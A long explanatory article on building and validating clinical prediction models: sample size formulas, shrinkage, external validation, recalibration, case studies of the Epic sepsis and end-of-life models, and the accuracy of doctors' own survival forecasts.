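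Adding patients does not correct a biased sample. Suppose 200 of 1,000 heart failure patients die within a year, and the hospital loses touch with 80 of the survivors and drops them from its data. That leaves 200 deaths among 920 patients, or 21.7%. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to include the true value in about 95 of 100 unbiased samples, is 19.1% to 24.4%, which still includes the true 20%. With a hundred times as many patients and the same pattern of losses, the estimate would again be 21.7%, but the interval would be 21.5% to 22.0%, which excludes the true value. Extra patients from one hospital also provide little information about another hospital whose patients differ.

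### Overfitting and shrinkage

Overfitting is a particular danger in small cohorts, where chance can make a predictor look much more strongly related to death than it is. The algorithm then gives it too much weight, and forecasts for new patients are too extreme.

One remedy is to multiply all the weights by a shrinkage factor S, a number below 1, and then reset the constant so that the average predicted risk stays correct. Suppose the constant alone gives a score of −1.73, a 15% risk, and one patient's predictors add 2.5, which raises her predicted risk to 68%. With S = 0.9, they add only 2.25, and her predicted risk is 63% (ignoring the small change in the constant). If the model were overfitted enough to require S = 0.5, her predicted risk would be 38%.

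*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) describes a model of one-year mortality among people with diabetes starting dialysis. Its developers had data on 394 patients, 84 of whom died. They estimated S by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model on many random resamples of the same patients to see how much of its performance is due to chance. S was 0.903, a sign of slight overfitting.

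Shrinkage works less well when the sample is very small. Developers have to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same few patients used to build the model, as Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) explain in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*. If the model looks excellent by luck, the estimated shrinkage is usually too mild, even though the model needs strong shrinkage. The lasso and ridge penalties have the same weakness.

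### Calculating a minimum for development

The alternative is to collect enough patients that the model needs little shrinkage in the first place. Riley and colleagues start from an older approximation:

S = 1 − p / LR

Here p is the number of parameters, or weights, that the algorithm has to estimate. LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits its development data than a model with no predictors. A useless parameter raises LR by about 1 on average, so p / LR is roughly the share of the improvement that comes from chance. For S to reach 0.9, LR must be ten times p.

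LR grows with the number of patients, n:

LR = −n × ln(1 − R²ₐ)

R²ₐ is the Cox-Snell R² in the development data, a counterpart for yes-or-no and survival outcomes of the share of variation that a model explains. Overfitting inflates it, so Riley and colleagues replace it with R²/S, where R² is the fit they expect in new patients. Rearranging gives the sample size:

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

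A model with 30 parameters, a target S of 0.9 and an expected R² of 0.1 needs an LR of 300. Since ln(1 − 0.1/0.9) is −0.118, each patient adds about 0.118 to LR, and the developers need about 2,550 patients. If 15% of them have the event, that is roughly 380 events.

Riley and colleagues add two further criteria. The model's apparent fit should exceed its corrected fit by no more than 0.05, on a scale where 1 is the best, which in this example takes about 980 patients. The developers should also be able to estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points, which takes about 200. The developers need the largest of the three sample sizes, which usually comes from the shrinkage criterion.

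The minimum depends heavily on R², which developers have to guess, preferably from earlier models for similar patients. If they expect 0.05 instead of 0.1, the minimum rises to 5,249 patients. They also have to include in p the parameters for every predictor they try, even those they discard. A predictor with three categories uses two parameters. The kidney transplant researchers narrowed 121 candidates to 14, so p for their model is at least 121.

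### Why statisticians gave up the rule of ten

For years researchers followed a simpler rule, which required at least ten events per candidate predictor. It came from simulations in the 1990s that mainly examined the accuracy of the predictors' weights, not of the forecasts. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (2016), van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues note that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported ten as a minimum. Riley and colleagues acknowledge having used the rule themselves.

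Their calculations show why no fixed number of events per parameter works. All the models in this table have a target S of 0.9 and 30 parameters, so the rule of ten would require 300 events for each.

| Outcome | Expected R² | Share with the event | Patients needed | Events needed | Events per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, less common | 0.10 | 10% | 2,548 | 255 | 8.5 |
| Hypothetical, as above | 0.10 | 15% | 2,548 | 382 | 12.7 |
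| Hypothetical, more common | 0.10 | 30% | 2,548 | 764 | 25.5 |
| Pre-eclampsia in pregnancy | 0.05 | 5% | 5,249 | 263 | 8.75 |
| Second blood clot after treatment for a first | 0.051 | about 13% | 5,143 | 692 | 23.1 |

The first three rows need the same number of patients because an R² of 0.1 is a better performance for a rarer event, and a model with a stronger signal overfits less. The highest possible R² depends on how common the event is. It is 0.48 when 10% of patients have the event and 0.71 when 30% do. A fairer comparison assumes that the model always explains 15% of the variation it could explain. It then needs about 2,400 patients if 30% have the event, 3,600 if 10% do, and nearly 17,000 if only 1% do. Rare events require much larger cohorts, but the number of events needed per parameter is not constant.

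### Enough on average, or enough this time

A development team gets only one dataset, which may by chance produce a worse model than is typical for its size. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a sample size that meets a target on average from one that meets it with high probability, which they call assurance. The formula above gives a sample size that meets the target on average.

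Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by simulation in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*. They treated a regression equation for complications in women with pre-eclampsia as the truth. They drew 1,000 development datasets of a given size, built a model on each, and tested every model on the same 100,000 simulated women. For ten parameters, the formula gave a minimum of 456 women, about 310 of them with complications.

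At that size, ordinary logistic regression had an average calibration slope of 0.89, close to the intended 0.9. But 95% of the slopes lay between 0.69 and 1.14, and only 57% of the models had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. A version of ridge regression raised that share to 70%, and it took about 1,000 women to reach 90%. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) also warns that a study of the recommended size can have an unacceptably low chance of producing a model close to its target.

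### Why flexible methods need more

A regression with ten predictors may have ten weights. Trees and neural networks given the same predictors estimate far more quantities, so they overfit more easily.

van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, tried to measure how much more data they need. They enlarged three real cohorts by copying each patient 6 to 20 times, generated new outcomes from known models, and fitted five methods to samples of increasing size. Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (another flexible method) still looked clearly better on their development data than on the test data at more than 200. This is the source of the common statement that flexible methods may need over ten times as many events.

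That figure is a rough guide. It partly reflects how much better a method performs on its training patients than on new ones, and random forests show this gap even when they forecast well. In the same study, their AUC on test patients was similar to that of logistic regression. The methods also ran largely on default settings.

The pre-eclampsia simulation compares accuracy on new patients directly. These are the averages for models built on 456 women:

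| Method | Error in forecast risk (percentage points) | AUC | Width of one woman's 95% range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 0.75 | 25 |
| Random forest, depth 3 | 9 | 0.72 | 21 |
| Random forest, depth 15 | 11 | 0.69 | 52 |
| Gradient boosting, depth 15 | 22 | 0.67 | 88 |

The true equation had an AUC of 0.76. It was itself a regression, which gave regression an advantage, and few developers would use boosted trees as deep as 15 levels on so few patients (City of Hope's trees had at most six levels). Still, the gap between the two forests shows that the settings can matter as much as the choice of method.

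Developers with plenty of data can find out how many patients are enough by drawing a learning curve. They train the model on larger and larger samples and see where its performance levels off. Silvey and Liu (2024) did this with four algorithms on 16 large clinical datasets in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*.

The methods that need the most data have often been used with the fewest events per predictor. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* reviewed 62 publications from 2019 and found a median of 8 events per predictor for regression-based models, but 1.7 for ensembles, which include random forests and boosted trees.

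### How stable one patient's forecast is

The last column of the table above shows how much a single woman's forecast depends on which 456 women were in the development data. With logistic regression, the middle 95% of a woman's 1,000 forecasts spanned 25 percentage points on average. Two models might put the same woman's risk at 55% and 80% yet perform almost equally well across all women, because errors for individuals largely cancel out in group averages. Riley and colleagues conclude that stable individual forecasts may require the largest samples of all. Stable forecasts can still be inaccurate, as the shallow forest's forecasts varied less than those of regression but were further from the truth.

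Training a model twice on the same data can produce different forecasts, because neural networks start from random weights and random forests pick patients and predictors at random. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained the same deep learning model on identical data and got significantly different rankings of the high-risk patients. Adding more patients does not fully remove this variation, but averaging the forecasts from several training runs reduces it.

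Developers' choices add further uncertainty. For *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), researchers trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer and applied them all to the same 100 patients. They varied the size of the training sample, the modelling choices, and how and where hospitals had measured the predictors. Larger samples considerably reduced the disagreement due to sample size, but the disagreement due to modelling choices and measurement remained large, even among models that performed well overall. Readers can't see this disagreement in a study that presents only one model. Like doctors, equally good models can disagree about a particular patient.

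### How many patients a test needs

A validation study estimates no weights, so the number of parameters no longer matters. The sample has to be large enough to measure the model's performance precisely. For a yes-or-no outcome, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, use a formula by Newcombe for the standard error (SE) of an AUC of C, measured on n patients:

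SE² = C(1 − C) × [1 + (n/2 − 1) × ((1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C))] / (events × non-events)

The 95% confidence interval is C ± 1.96 × SE. Here it is for an AUC of 0.75 in a test on 1,500 patients:

| Events among 1,500 patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.60 to 0.90 |

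Validations in the oncology review had a median of 50 events, which is too few to tell whether a model is mediocre or very good. Adding 13,500 patients without the event would still leave the interval for the model's performance at 0.68 to 0.82.

There is no such simple formula for censored survival times, but the C-index behaves in much the same way. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) drew samples from the records of over 2 million British patients, 10,000 for each of 12 event counts. For the women's version of QRISK2, whose C-index in the full data was 0.792, more than 80% of samples with 100 events gave a C-index within 5% of that value, between about 0.75 and 0.83. They recommend at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more.

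Published studies have used far fewer. Collins and colleagues cite a test of a surgical risk score on 155 patients, eight of whom died. The reported C-index was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.91 to 0.99, but Newcombe's formula gives a lower limit of 0.87. Another study had a single event and reported a C-index of 1.00, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.00.

Checking calibration takes more events than checking ranking. For a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with Covid-19, Riley and colleagues calculated that an interval 0.1 wide for the AUC would take 149 events, while an interval 0.3 wide for the calibration slope would take 408 events, among 949 patients. They also simulated testing the model on samples of 100 patients, assuming it was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a forecast risk of 90%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 60% to 100% depending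 on the sample. In the British data, even samples with 1,000 events did not fully show how far QRISK2 overestimated the risk of the women it rated highest.

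## Tests on patients the model has not seen

A large test group gives a precise result, but the result applies only to patients like those in the group. A model may forecast well at the hospital where researchers built it and badly at another in the same city. Researchers therefore test models in stages, starting with the patients most like those used to build the model and then moving on to patients from later years and other places.

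### From resampling to live records

The easiest tests, cross-validation and bootstrapping, reuse the development patients. To correct an AUC by bootstrapping, developers draw a random sample of the same size from their patients, in which some people appear several times and others not at all. They build a model on this sample, measure its AUC on both the sample and the original patients, and repeat the process a few hundred times. Suppose the AUC averages 0.82 on the random samples and 0.77 on the original patients. The gap of 0.05 estimates how much overfitting inflates the AUC. If the final model has an AUC of 0.80 on its development patients, the corrected AUC is 0.75.

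The correction works only if developers repeat, in each resample, every step that used the outcomes. If a team chose its predictors once and then only refitted the model with them in each resample, it would miss the overfitting that came from the selection.

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, class both these methods and setting aside a random share of patients as internal validation, because the test patients come from the same population as the development patients. Internal validation can expose overfitting, but not a fault that all the records share. If a hospital is never told about a third of its patients' deaths, the development and test records will both be missing those deaths, and the forecasts will look right.

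Temporal validation tests the model on later patients from the same hospital. It can show whether forecasts remain accurate after a new drug, a new coding system or a change in who comes to the hospital, but the doctors and their habits stay largely the same. External validation uses patients from another place or source, where all of these may differ at once.

Researchers use the labels "internal" and "external" loosely. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* describes a model trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. The paper calls a test on 650 patients from MIMIC-IV external and a test on 73 patients from the researchers' own emergency department internal. The reverse would be more accurate, because the MIMIC-IV records come from the same hospital as the training data.

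In a silent run, the model makes forecasts from live records, but doctors do not see the forecasts and so cannot base treatment on them. Archived records are tidier than live ones because staff have had time to enter late results and correct diagnosis codes. City of Hope's silent run showed that most patients at its community clinics got no usable forecast, a problem that archived records could easily have hidden. But a silent run usually takes place at one hospital, so it does not replace tests elsewhere.

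### Why accuracy changes from place to place

Hospitals can differ in their mix of patients, for example if one sees older people or more advanced cancers, and in what happens to patients with the same recorded characteristics. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) call the first difference covariate shift and the second concept shift. Better treatment is a common cause of concept shift, since two patients with identical tumours may have different prognoses if only one hospital offers an effective drug. Unrecorded differences between patients, such as tumour mutations that nobody tested for, also cause it.

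Hospitals also record the same facts differently. A Stanford model for patients with metastatic cancer uses phrases from doctors' notes, and "total by" is one of the phrases that most often lower its survival forecasts. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) traces the phrase to notes that track tumour size, mainly for patients in clinical trials. Patients often enter such trials after standard treatments have failed. If doctors at another hospital word these notes differently, the model loses one of its main predictors.

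Medical images vary with the scanner, and microscope slides vary with how the laboratory stains them. Kim and Hwang (2026), in *CRUX*, combined CT scans and slides to predict survival in lung cancer, and kept one of five hospitals, with 446 patients, for the external test. A network that related the scans directly to the slides lost accuracy there. The best C-index, 0.761, came from a network that linked them through a short text giving the patient's age, sex, smoking history and tumour location. Kim and Hwang plausibly attribute the loss to scanners and staining, but the outside hospital also has different patients and treatments, and a test at one hospital cannot separate these causes.

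The way researchers select test patients can also matter. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained a language model on narratives generated from US cancer registry cases and tested it on 6,668 liver cancer patients at 12 Chinese hospitals. The change of setting made this an unusually demanding test. For the survival forecasts, they kept only 4,190 of these patients, excluding those with missing follow-up or incomplete staging and those who died around the time of surgery. A doctor making a forecast before an operation could not exclude this last group, because the doctor would not yet know who was in it.

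### Recalibration when the event rate halves

Suppose a second hospital adopts model X, the heart failure model that was perfectly calibrated at the first hospital, where 20% of patients died within a year. At the second hospital, only 10% die within a year. The second hospital's best response depends on why its death rate is lower.

One possibility is that it has healthier patients. Suppose 750 of its 1,000 patients are in the low-risk group, 200 in the middle group and 50 in the high-risk group. Model X's unchanged forecasts of 4%, 20% and 60% then add up to 100 deaths. If 30, 40 and 30 patients die in the three groups, matching the forecasts, the model needs no correction. Its AUC still falls from 0.825 to 0.77, because more of the patients have similar risks and are therefore harder to rank.

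The hospital may instead have the same mix of patients but treat them better, so that Model X forecasts 200 deaths when 100 occur. The simplest recalibration keeps the model's weights and changes only its constant. Analysts convert each risk to a score (the logarithm of the odds), then subtract the same amount from every score, chosen so that the forecasts add up to 100 deaths. Here the amount is 1.05, and subtracting it multiplies each patient's predicted odds of dying by 0.35.

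| Group | Patients | Deaths at the new hospital | Original forecast | Recalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 7 | 4% | 1.4% |
| Middle | 300 | 24 | 20% | 8% |
| High | 200 | 69 | 60% | 34% |

Recalibration does not change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays at 0.83, but it does change who gets a home visit. If the team visits everyone with a forecast risk of 10% or more, it would see 500 patients using the original forecasts, 93 of whom die within the year. Using the recalibrated forecasts, it would see 200 patients, 69 of whom die. Net benefit rises from 0.048 to 0.054, because at this threshold avoiding 276 unnecessary visits outweighs missing 24 more patients who die.

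Changing the constant was enough because I chose numbers in which better treatment cut everyone's odds by the same proportion.

 If the forecasts are also too spread out, analysts can fit

new score = a + b × old score

where a moves all the scores up or down and b below 1 pulls them together. If individual predictors have different effects at the new hospital, analysts have to re-estimate the weights, which takes many more patients.

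A third possibility is that the hospital's records miss half the deaths. Gensheimer and colleagues warn that sicker patients are more likely to drop out of hospital records, so a well-calibrated model appears to predict too many deaths. Recalibrating it to these records would make correct forecasts wrong. A hospital should therefore check its death data against an outside source before recalibrating the model.

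### Six surgical cohorts and the word "validated"

Bertsimas and colleagues measured how much a model's calibration depends on where it is tested. They used records from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan of patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They built each model on one hospital's records and tested it on records from the others. The models predicted recurrence within five years from seven predictors, such as the number and size of the liver tumours. The researchers analysed patients who had surgery alone separately from those who also had chemotherapy.

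The surgery-alone models from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore had an average calibration error below 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 35 points in Graz. Five-year recurrence-free survival was 22% at Johns Hopkins and about 25% in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but 62% in Graz. The event rate in Graz was about half that at Johns Hopkins (38% against 78%), much as in the heart failure example.

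Across all pairs of hospitals, calibration error rose as the cohorts grew less alike. The rank correlation between error and a statistical measure of difference was 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. This is partly because the measure of difference includes the outcome. A model with a baseline recurrence rate of 78% must be badly calibrated where 38% of patients have a recurrence, unless its predictors account for the gap. Patients in Graz had fewer liver tumours on average (1.1 against 2.9) and no cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, yet the forecasts still missed most of the 40-point difference. Some of the error may also come from overfitting, as the Johns Hopkins models were developed on only 157 patients.

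If researchers had tested the Johns Hopkins models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, they could have reported successful external validation on two other continents. Collins and colleagues make the general point in the TRIPOD+AI statement: "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." It is more useful to report where and when a model was tested, along with the event rate and calibration found there.

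Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a hospital choosing among published models compare its event rate with those of the hospitals where the models were built. In the surgery-alone groups, the model from the hospital with the most similar recurrence-free survival always had the best or second-best calibration. But a well-calibrated model could still be of little use. The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, but it predicted a risk between 20% and 45% for nearly everyone, and its net benefit was about the same as treating every patient.

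### Epic's End of Life Care Index

Hospitals often get models from the company that supplies their records software. Epic Systems, a large US supplier, offers an End of Life Care Index that scores adults from 0 to 100 by their risk of dying within a year. Epic reported AUCs of 0.89 to 0.90 at three sites and an AUC of 0.86 for cancer patients.

Gensheimer and colleagues tested Epic's index and the Stanford model mentioned above on 1,399 outpatients with metastatic cancer at Stanford's clinics in 2021 and 2022. They could determine one-year survival for 1,283 patients, of whom 297 (23%) died within a year. Epic's index flags patients who score 45 or more, and it flagged 484 people. The researchers set the Stanford model's threshold so that it flagged the same number.

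| | Epic index | Stanford model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Share of deaths flagged (sensitivity) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| PPV as published | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| PPV recalculated from sensitivity | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The published PPV of 0.65 cannot be right, because even if all 297 patients who died had been among the 484 flagged, the PPV would have been only 0.61. A sensitivity of 0.75 means the Stanford model flagged about 223 of the patients who died, which gives a PPV of 0.46. The model still did better than Epic's index, which flagged 186 of those patients.

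The Stanford model was trained on records up to 2020 from about 12,300 Stanford patients with metastatic cancer. Because the comparison was also done at Stanford, it was a temporal test for that model and an external one for Epic's. The Stanford model uses 4,279 predictors, while Epic's index is a logistic regression for all adults and does not include cancer stage. Gensheimer and colleagues say that their model would not work well at another hospital. Their result supports building a local model if a hospital has the data and staff, but it does not show that the Stanford model is better for every hospital.

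At Stanford, the index had a higher PPV than Epic had reported (0.38 versus 0.25), even though its AUC was lower. The PPV was higher because death was more common at Stanford, where 23% of patients died within a year, compared with about 1.5% in Epic's development data. A hospital that looked only at PPV would have concluded that the index performed better than Epic had reported.

The patient mix probably explains part of the fall in AUC. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, found two other tests of the index. Its AUC was 0.82 among 215,731 people aged 65 or older and 0.71 among 871 cancer inpatients. Ranking patients by risk is easier when the group includes both healthy and dying people than when everyone is seriously ill. Even the best of these results is below Epic's figure of 0.89. Epic's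 index of deterioration in hospital came closer to the company's figure, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 compared with the reported 0.80.

### The Epic sepsis model, before and after

An earlier test had already found that an Epic model performed much worse in a hospital than the company reported. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan. According to Patel and colleagues, its AUC there was 0.63. Its sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and its PPV was 12%, meaning about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

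Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with boosted trees and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, while the first version ran silently on the same patients. The second version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

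This is a clear improvement, but it came partly from replacing a single model for every hospital with versions tuned on each health system's own records. Each system tested its own version, so the results are closer to four temporal validations than to an external one. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before they had a blood count.

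The figures also depend on whether a study counts patients or individual scores. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies count each patient once, for example by using the highest score during the stay. When Wong and colleagues counted every score and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the PPV fell to between 2% and 4%. Staff would have to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one case. Hospitals can reduce this work by silencing repeat alerts. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

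### What very large cohorts add

Delphi-2M is a neural network similar in design to those behind chatbots. It reads a person's past diagnoses in order, with the age at each, and forecasts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and of death. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, and tested it in three ways.

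| Test | People | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Participants held out of training, next diagnosis | 100,639 | 0.76 |
| Participants still alive in July 2020, diagnoses a year or more later | 471,057 | 0.69 |
| Danish national registries, without retraining | 1.93 million | 0.67 |

The next diagnosis often follows within weeks from an illness already in the record, so it is easier to predict than one at least a year away. The fall from 0.76 to 0.69 therefore does not show that the model became less accurate over time. The later test also included most of the people used for training, so it tested the model on new years more than on new people. The drop from 0.69 to 0.67 is the fairest measure of how much accuracy the model lost when applied to Danish patients. It is small, especially since the Danish records lacked the information on weight, smoking and alcohol that the model normally uses.

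With so many people, the researchers could compare the countries disease by disease, whereas a study of a few thousand patients would have too few cases of most diseases. The model generally predicted the same diseases well in Britain and Denmark, with a correlation of 0.76. However, an AUC does not show whether the model forecast the right disease rates for Danes.

The dataset was large but still biased. UK Biobank mostly recruited people aged 40 to 70, and its records contain no deaths before recruitment because participants had to be alive to join. Its volunteers are also wealthier and more often white than the British population. Only some participants' records include hospital data, and the model learned this pattern. It predicts sepsis, which hospitals usually diagnose, at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. Part of that difference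 may be real illness, but part reflects which records the study had obtained. The held-out participants' records have the same gaps, so a model that learns them scores better in internal validation.

A lung cancer model presented in October 2025 has the opposite problem, because its external test included few recurrences. The model uses CT scans and clinical data from before surgery to predict recurrence. The ASCO Post's *External Validation Confirms Ability of AI Model to Stratify Recurrence Risk* gives a recurrence rate of 27.8% in the internal validation group and 6.3%, or about 16 recurrences, among the 252 external patients, who came from a hospital in Estonia.

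In the external group, patients the model rated high-risk had 3.55 times the hazard of recurrence or death of those it rated low-risk. Dividing patients by cancer stage gave a ratio of 3.12. With 16 events split evenly between the two groups, the 95% confidence interval for the model's ratio would run from about 1.3 to 9.5. Including deaths without recurrence would add events and narrow the interval somewhat, but the model's advantage over staging could easily be due to chance. The ratios also don't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If the model's forecasts still reflected a 28% recurrence rate, they would be more than four times too high in Estonia without changing the hazard ratio.

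### What the guidelines ask for

Two guidelines address these weaknesses. TRIPOD+AI, which replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, lists 27 items that a study should report, whether it uses regression or machine learning. For example, researchers should explain how they chose any risk threshold and describe how the development and test data differ in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. A reader could then see that a lung cancer model was developed on patients with a 28% recurrence rate and tested on patients with a 6% rate.

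TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, but a study can fully report a poor method. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the method itself. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, covering the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Assessors also judge whether the patients, predictors and outcome fit the use they have in mind, since a sound test on hospital inpatients may be irrelevant to a family doctor.

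*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review that used PROBAST+AI, rated an area of a study at high risk of bias if the answer to any question in it was "no" or "probably no", and rated a study low risk only if all four areas passed. A study with a 90% chance of passing each of the 18 questions about testing, independently of the others, would pass them all only 15% of the time. A high-risk rating is therefore a reason to find out what went wrong, but does not by itself show that the forecasts are bad.

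Even so, Moons and colleagues conclude from two decades of reviews that most published models are of poor quality, including those based on machine learning. Bertsimas and colleagues cite a review of models for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver, in which nearly all the studies reported discrimination but fewer than half assessed calibration. For *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, Santos and Amorim-Lopes (2025) searched leading journals up to September 2022 for cancer models with both an external validation and some test of clinical usefulness. They included 56 of the 636 papers they read in full, though they excluded some of the others for unrelated reasons, such as using genetic data.

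Poor reporting can make it impossible to tell whether a study was sound. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* omitted a full PROBAST+AI assessment because many of the studies it reviewed did not describe their safeguards against data leakage, their tuning or their calibration, so the ratings would mostly have measured missing information. It is too early to say how much the new guidelines have improved practice. Many of those studies were older than PROBAST+AI, and *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, which provides a scoring system for compliance with TRIPOD+AI, came out only in December 2025.

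## How accurate doctors' own forecasts are

A hospital that adopts a model needs to know how accurate its doctors' own forecasts already are. Since at least 1972, researchers have compared doctors' survival forecasts with actual outcomes. Their best-known finding is that doctors' forecasts for dying patients are accurate only 20% of the time, but this figure depends heavily on what counts as accurate.

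### Hospice patients in Chicago

The 20% figure comes from Christakis and Lamont's *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000), which followed patients who entered five outpatient hospice programmes in Chicago during 130 days in 1996. When a hospice reported an admission, the researchers telephoned the referring doctor and asked how long the patient had to live. The doctors gave their best guess to the researchers, not the patient, so they had little reason to soften it. The analysis covers 343 doctors and 468 patients, and half of the patients died within 24 days.

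Christakis and Lamont called a forecast accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as predicted. A 30-day forecast, for example, was accurate if the patient died between about day 20 and day 40. By this rule, 20% of the forecasts were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic.

The rule is so strict that a score of 20% is not in itself a sign of bad judgement. Suppose a group of patients all have the same constant daily risk of dying, with a median survival of 24 days, and a forecaster knows this exactly. If she predicts 24 days for everyone, only 23% of her forecasts will count as accurate, and no other number would get her above 25%. The maximum may be higher for real patients, because their risks change over time.

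The direction of the errors is better evidence. The Chicago doctors were too optimistic for 63% of patients and too pessimistic for 17%, whereas the ideal forecaster would be too optimistic for 37% and too pessimistic for 40%. If she predicted the average survival instead of the median, those figures would be 49% and 26%, because a few patients live much longer and raise the average to 35 days. The doctors overestimated survival much more often than she would with either method, so they really were too optimistic. They also did worse under a looser rule, with 34% of their forecasts within a factor of two of actual survival, compared with 46% of hers.

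Christakis and Lamont also report that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. This is the average of each patient's ratio of predicted to actual survival, so a few very early deaths can raise it sharply. A patient who was given 90 days and died after three contributes a ratio of 30. In a commentary published by CancerNetwork, Zhong and Lynn object to scoring forecasts by ratio because a family may not consider the difference between two days and four a serious error. However, the study left out 117 patients who died before the researchers could reach their doctors, and forecasts for these patients would probably have been too long.

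In the study, each extra year that a doctor had known a patient raised the odds of an overly pessimistic forecast, compared with an accurate one, by 12% (confidence interval 2% to 22%). The study is often cited as showing that doctors become less accurate as they get to know a patient. These forecasts were too short, whereas attachment, the usual explanation, should make them too long. Julia Smith, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, gives that explanation, saying that doctors hate to admit that a patient they have known for a long time is close to death. Experience had a clearer effect. The quarter of doctors with the most years in practice had 63% lower odds of an optimistic error and 78% lower odds of a pessimistic one.

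### Months, categories and percentages

White, Reid and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, collected 42 studies and sorted them by the kind of answer clinicians gave. When clinicians chose from a list of time periods, they were right between 23% and 78% of the time, depending on the study. The number of options does not explain the spread, since clinicians were right 73% of the time in one study with seven options and 34% in another. The first study's options included "2–5 years" and "6–10 years", while the second's ran from 24 hours to six months.

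When clinicians predicted a length of time, their median forecast ranged from 86 days shorter than the median survival to 93 days longer, and most forecasts were too long. The 86-day figure is doubtful because the review lists a median forecast of 25 days and a median survival of 111 days for that study, yet describes the same doctors as overly optimistic. If the forecast was really 25 weeks, it was 64 days too long. The next-largest underestimate in the review is 14 days.

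In three studies, clinicians estimated the percentage chance that a patient would survive six months, and their estimates had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78. White and colleagues suggest that percentages may be slightly more accurate than the other formats. However, an AUC measures only how well the estimates rank patients, so it can't be compared with the share of patients put in the right category. Percentages can also be badly calibrated, as at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where clinicians overestimated the risk of death.

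A fairer test of forecast format uses the same clinicians and patients throughout. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) did this with data from PiPS2, a study of 1,833 people with incurable cancer at 27 palliative care sites in England and Wales. A doctor and a nurse each made several forecasts for nearly every patient. Half the patients died within 45 days.

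| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| "Days", "weeks" or "months", agreed by doctor and nurse | Right for 62% of patients |
| One of ten periods, most of them one or two weeks long (doctors) | Right for 32% of patients |
| Chance of surviving 30 days (doctors) | Average forecast 58%, actual survival 60% |
| Chance of surviving 60 days (doctors) | Average forecast 43%, actual survival 43% |

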